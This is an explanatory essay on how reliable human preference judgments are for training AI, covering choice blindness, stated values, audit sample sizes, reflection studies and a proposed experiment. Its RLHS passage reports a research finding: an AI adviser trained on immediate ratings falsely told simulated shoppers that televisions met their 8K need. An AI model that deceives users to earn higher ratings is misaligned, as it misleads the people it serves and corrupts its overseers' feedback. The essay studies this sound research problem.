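**Asking annotators for reasons** can reveal that they misread the question, but people will also explain choices they never made. Wu asked 50 people to choose between AI responses and then explain their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page secretly presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected. People failed to report the swap in 91% of these cases. One person had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with the Devil. When shown the other response, which said that Lucifer was a planet, they praised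 its "specific and accurate information".

The page showed only one response, so people couldn't compare it with the other. Some may have noticed the swap without saying so, and 40% of participants showed some awareness of it. Even so, a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a considered choice. Wu suggests asking people to state their criteria before they choose. The developer can then check whether the choice fits the criteria, though people may feel obliged to follow a rule they wrote too quickly.

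Annotators' answers can be compared with free-text statements of what they want from an AI, written before they see any responses. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 such statements collected by PRISM. It found that 49% of people asked for truthfulness, while fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to include unpopular views. They also disagreed about whether an AI should seem human, and many distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request.

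These statements aren't a perfect standard either. They averaged 40 words, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat them as "top of mind" preferences. Two people who coded the same statements had an agreement score of only 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between how important people said a quality was and how they later rated it in conversations. The statements may have been superficial, or people may want different things in different conversations.

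A developer can run the check by having someone read an annotator's statement and predict that annotator's choices without seeing them. The same person then predicts the same choices from a different annotator's statement. If both sets of predictions are equally accurate, a match shows only that most people want similar things. When predictions from the annotator's own statement fail, the developer can ask the annotator about the conflict instead of assuming that either the statement or the choices reflect their true view.

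### How many repeats an audit needs

Suppose 400 repeated items show that 20% of answers changed. If the answers are independent, the margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.039,

or about 4 percentage points. That is enough to estimate one format's rate of change, but comparing two formats requires many more repeats. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 20% and 25%, at the usual 5% significance level, each format needs

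(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090 repeats.

Several answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because some annotators change their minds more than others. If each person repeats *m* items and the correlation between changes by the same person is *ρ*, the developer should multiply the total by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With *ρ* at 0.1 and a starting total of 1,100, this gives the following totals.

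| Repeats per person | Repeats needed per format | People needed per format |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1,540 | 308 |
| 20 | 3,190 | 160 |

Having the same people use both formats could reduce these numbers, since each person would serve as their own comparison.

Existing studies fall far short of this. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people asked again stuck with 73.9% of the choices they had called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". These figures come from 46 and 29 repeats, so the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 22 points, even before accounting for the fact that only ten people took part.

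A developer learns even less about individual annotators from an audit. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If an annotator changes their answer on 20% of 20 repeats, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points. A developer could spot someone who answers almost at random, but couldn't reliably rank ordinary annotators.

To compare formats fairly, the developer also needs to count the same kind of change in both. Suppose an annotator scores two responses 80 and 60 on Monday, then 60 and 40 the following week. Both scores moved by 20 points, so they count as two inconsistencies under the 15-point rule, but the annotator still prefers the same response. Converting each pair of scores into a winner or a tie makes the inconsistency rates more comparable, provided that the comparison format also allows ties.

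The share of answers that change when questions are repeated doesn't show whether a person made slips or had no firm view. If a person has a firm preference on every pair but gives the wrong answer 11% of the time, about 20% of repeated answers will change. The rate is also 20% if they have firm views on 60% of pairs and toss a coin on the rest. Asking about the changed pairs several more times would help distinguish these cases, because someone who made a slip would mostly return to one answer, while someone without a view would keep splitting between the two.

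### When a stable answer measures the wrong thing

An annotator who always chooses the longer response can pass every repeat test, and so can one who judges carefully but lacks a crucial fact. Asking again won't help if the annotator still lacks that fact.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this problem with AI systems that advised simulated shoppers. A language model played the shopper, chose a product and rated the advice. In one example, the shopper needed a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three options had it. An adviser trained on immediate ratings falsely said that two did. A shopper who believed this could give the advice the same high rating each time they were asked, until the television arrived.

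Liang and colleagues scored how well each purchase worked out. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that didn't meet the shopper's need scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price among suitable options divided by the price paid. As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose while the purchase score fell below zero. When the simulated shoppers saw the outcome of a purchase before rating the advice, training raised both. In a study with people, participants made better purchases and were more satisfied when their adviser had been trained on ratings given after the outcome. The training ratings came from a language model, so the experiment doesn't show how often human annotators give high ratings to advice that leads to a bad purchase.

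### What time, information and discussion change

Information can change a preference without making it less genuine, as it did for Hsee's students judging CD players. Reflection is harder to interpret, because people who think again may find a better reason or talk themselves further into their first answer.

In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested reflection and discussion in a study of 1,173 Americans. People read a short, neutral introduction to a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, and rated their view on a 7-point scale. They then spent seven minutes watching an unrelated video, writing answers to questions about their view, or discussing their view with an AI that asked similar questions without taking sides. They rated their view again, discussed the policy in groups of three, and gave a final rating.

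| | Video | Writing | AI-guided reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer before the discussion | 17.4% | 23.0% | 30.1% |
| Moved between for, neutral and against | 6.4% | 7.4% | 13.8% |
| Average change before the discussion | 0.24 points | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Average change from first answer to last | 0.79 points | 0.76 | 0.73 |

Reflection studies need a control group because some people change their answers without being prompted to reconsider. In the video group, about one person in six did so after seven minutes, so only the additional 12.7 percentage points in the AI-guided group can be attributed to guided reflection. Writing alone made people's positions slightly more extreme than the video did, so time to think doesn't necessarily produce a more balanced judgment.

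By the end, all three groups had moved about equally far from their first answers. For people who had watched the video, more of that change came during the discussion, which suggests that AI-guided reflection made some of the change happen earlier. The discussion also narrowed the gap between the most extreme views in each group. People may have persuaded one another with good reasons, or they may have given way to the majority. Every participant joined a discussion, so the experiment can't show how much their answers would have changed in the same time without one.

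The study concerned public policies, and the effects could be smaller for AI responses. Few annotators would change their choice between two polite greetings after seven minutes of reflection. More might change their judgment of advice about a withheld deposit, especially if they learn that the tenant must first send a written demand.

### Testing both formats against reflected answers

None of these experiments shows whether ratings or comparisons come closer to what people think after reflection. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether language models' direct comparisons matched the differences between their judgments of single items. It suggests asking people the same questions to see which format better recovers their stated values, which would be part of a suitable test. Giving people time to reflect before they state their values would set a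 more demanding standard than a short statement alone.

In such a test, the same people would rate and compare the same responses in separate sessions, with the order of the formats chosen at random. Some would repeat a format instead of switching, as in the Dutch study of job values, to show how much answers vary anyway. A week or two later, everyone would judge the responses a final time without seeing their earlier answers. Before doing so, they would receive one of four treatments, again at random:

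- an unrelated task of the same length
- extra time and questions about their reasons
- checked facts, such as the legal steps for recovering a deposit
- the same facts, followed by a discussion with people who disagree

To avoid favouring either format, half the participants could finish with ratings and half with comparisons. If everyone finished with comparisons, earlier comparisons might match them better merely because the task was the same. The researchers would convert all the ratings into winners and ties, then measure how often each format's original answers matched the final ones, separately for each type of final question. They would need about 1,250 pairs per format to distinguish a 70% match from a 75% match, before adjusting for several answers per person.

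The pairs should also separate accuracy from warmth and length. In some pairs, the more accurate response would be less warm, and in others it would be the longer or shorter one. The researchers should report results for each kind of pair separately, because opposite results could cancel out in an overall average.

The researchers would also need to repeat the final questions after another week or two. If people changed the answers they gave after reflection as often as their original ones, reflection wouldn't have produced more settled judgments. If the answers stayed the same, the researchers could check whether they match behaviour, for example by letting people choose which of two responses to use for a problem of their own.
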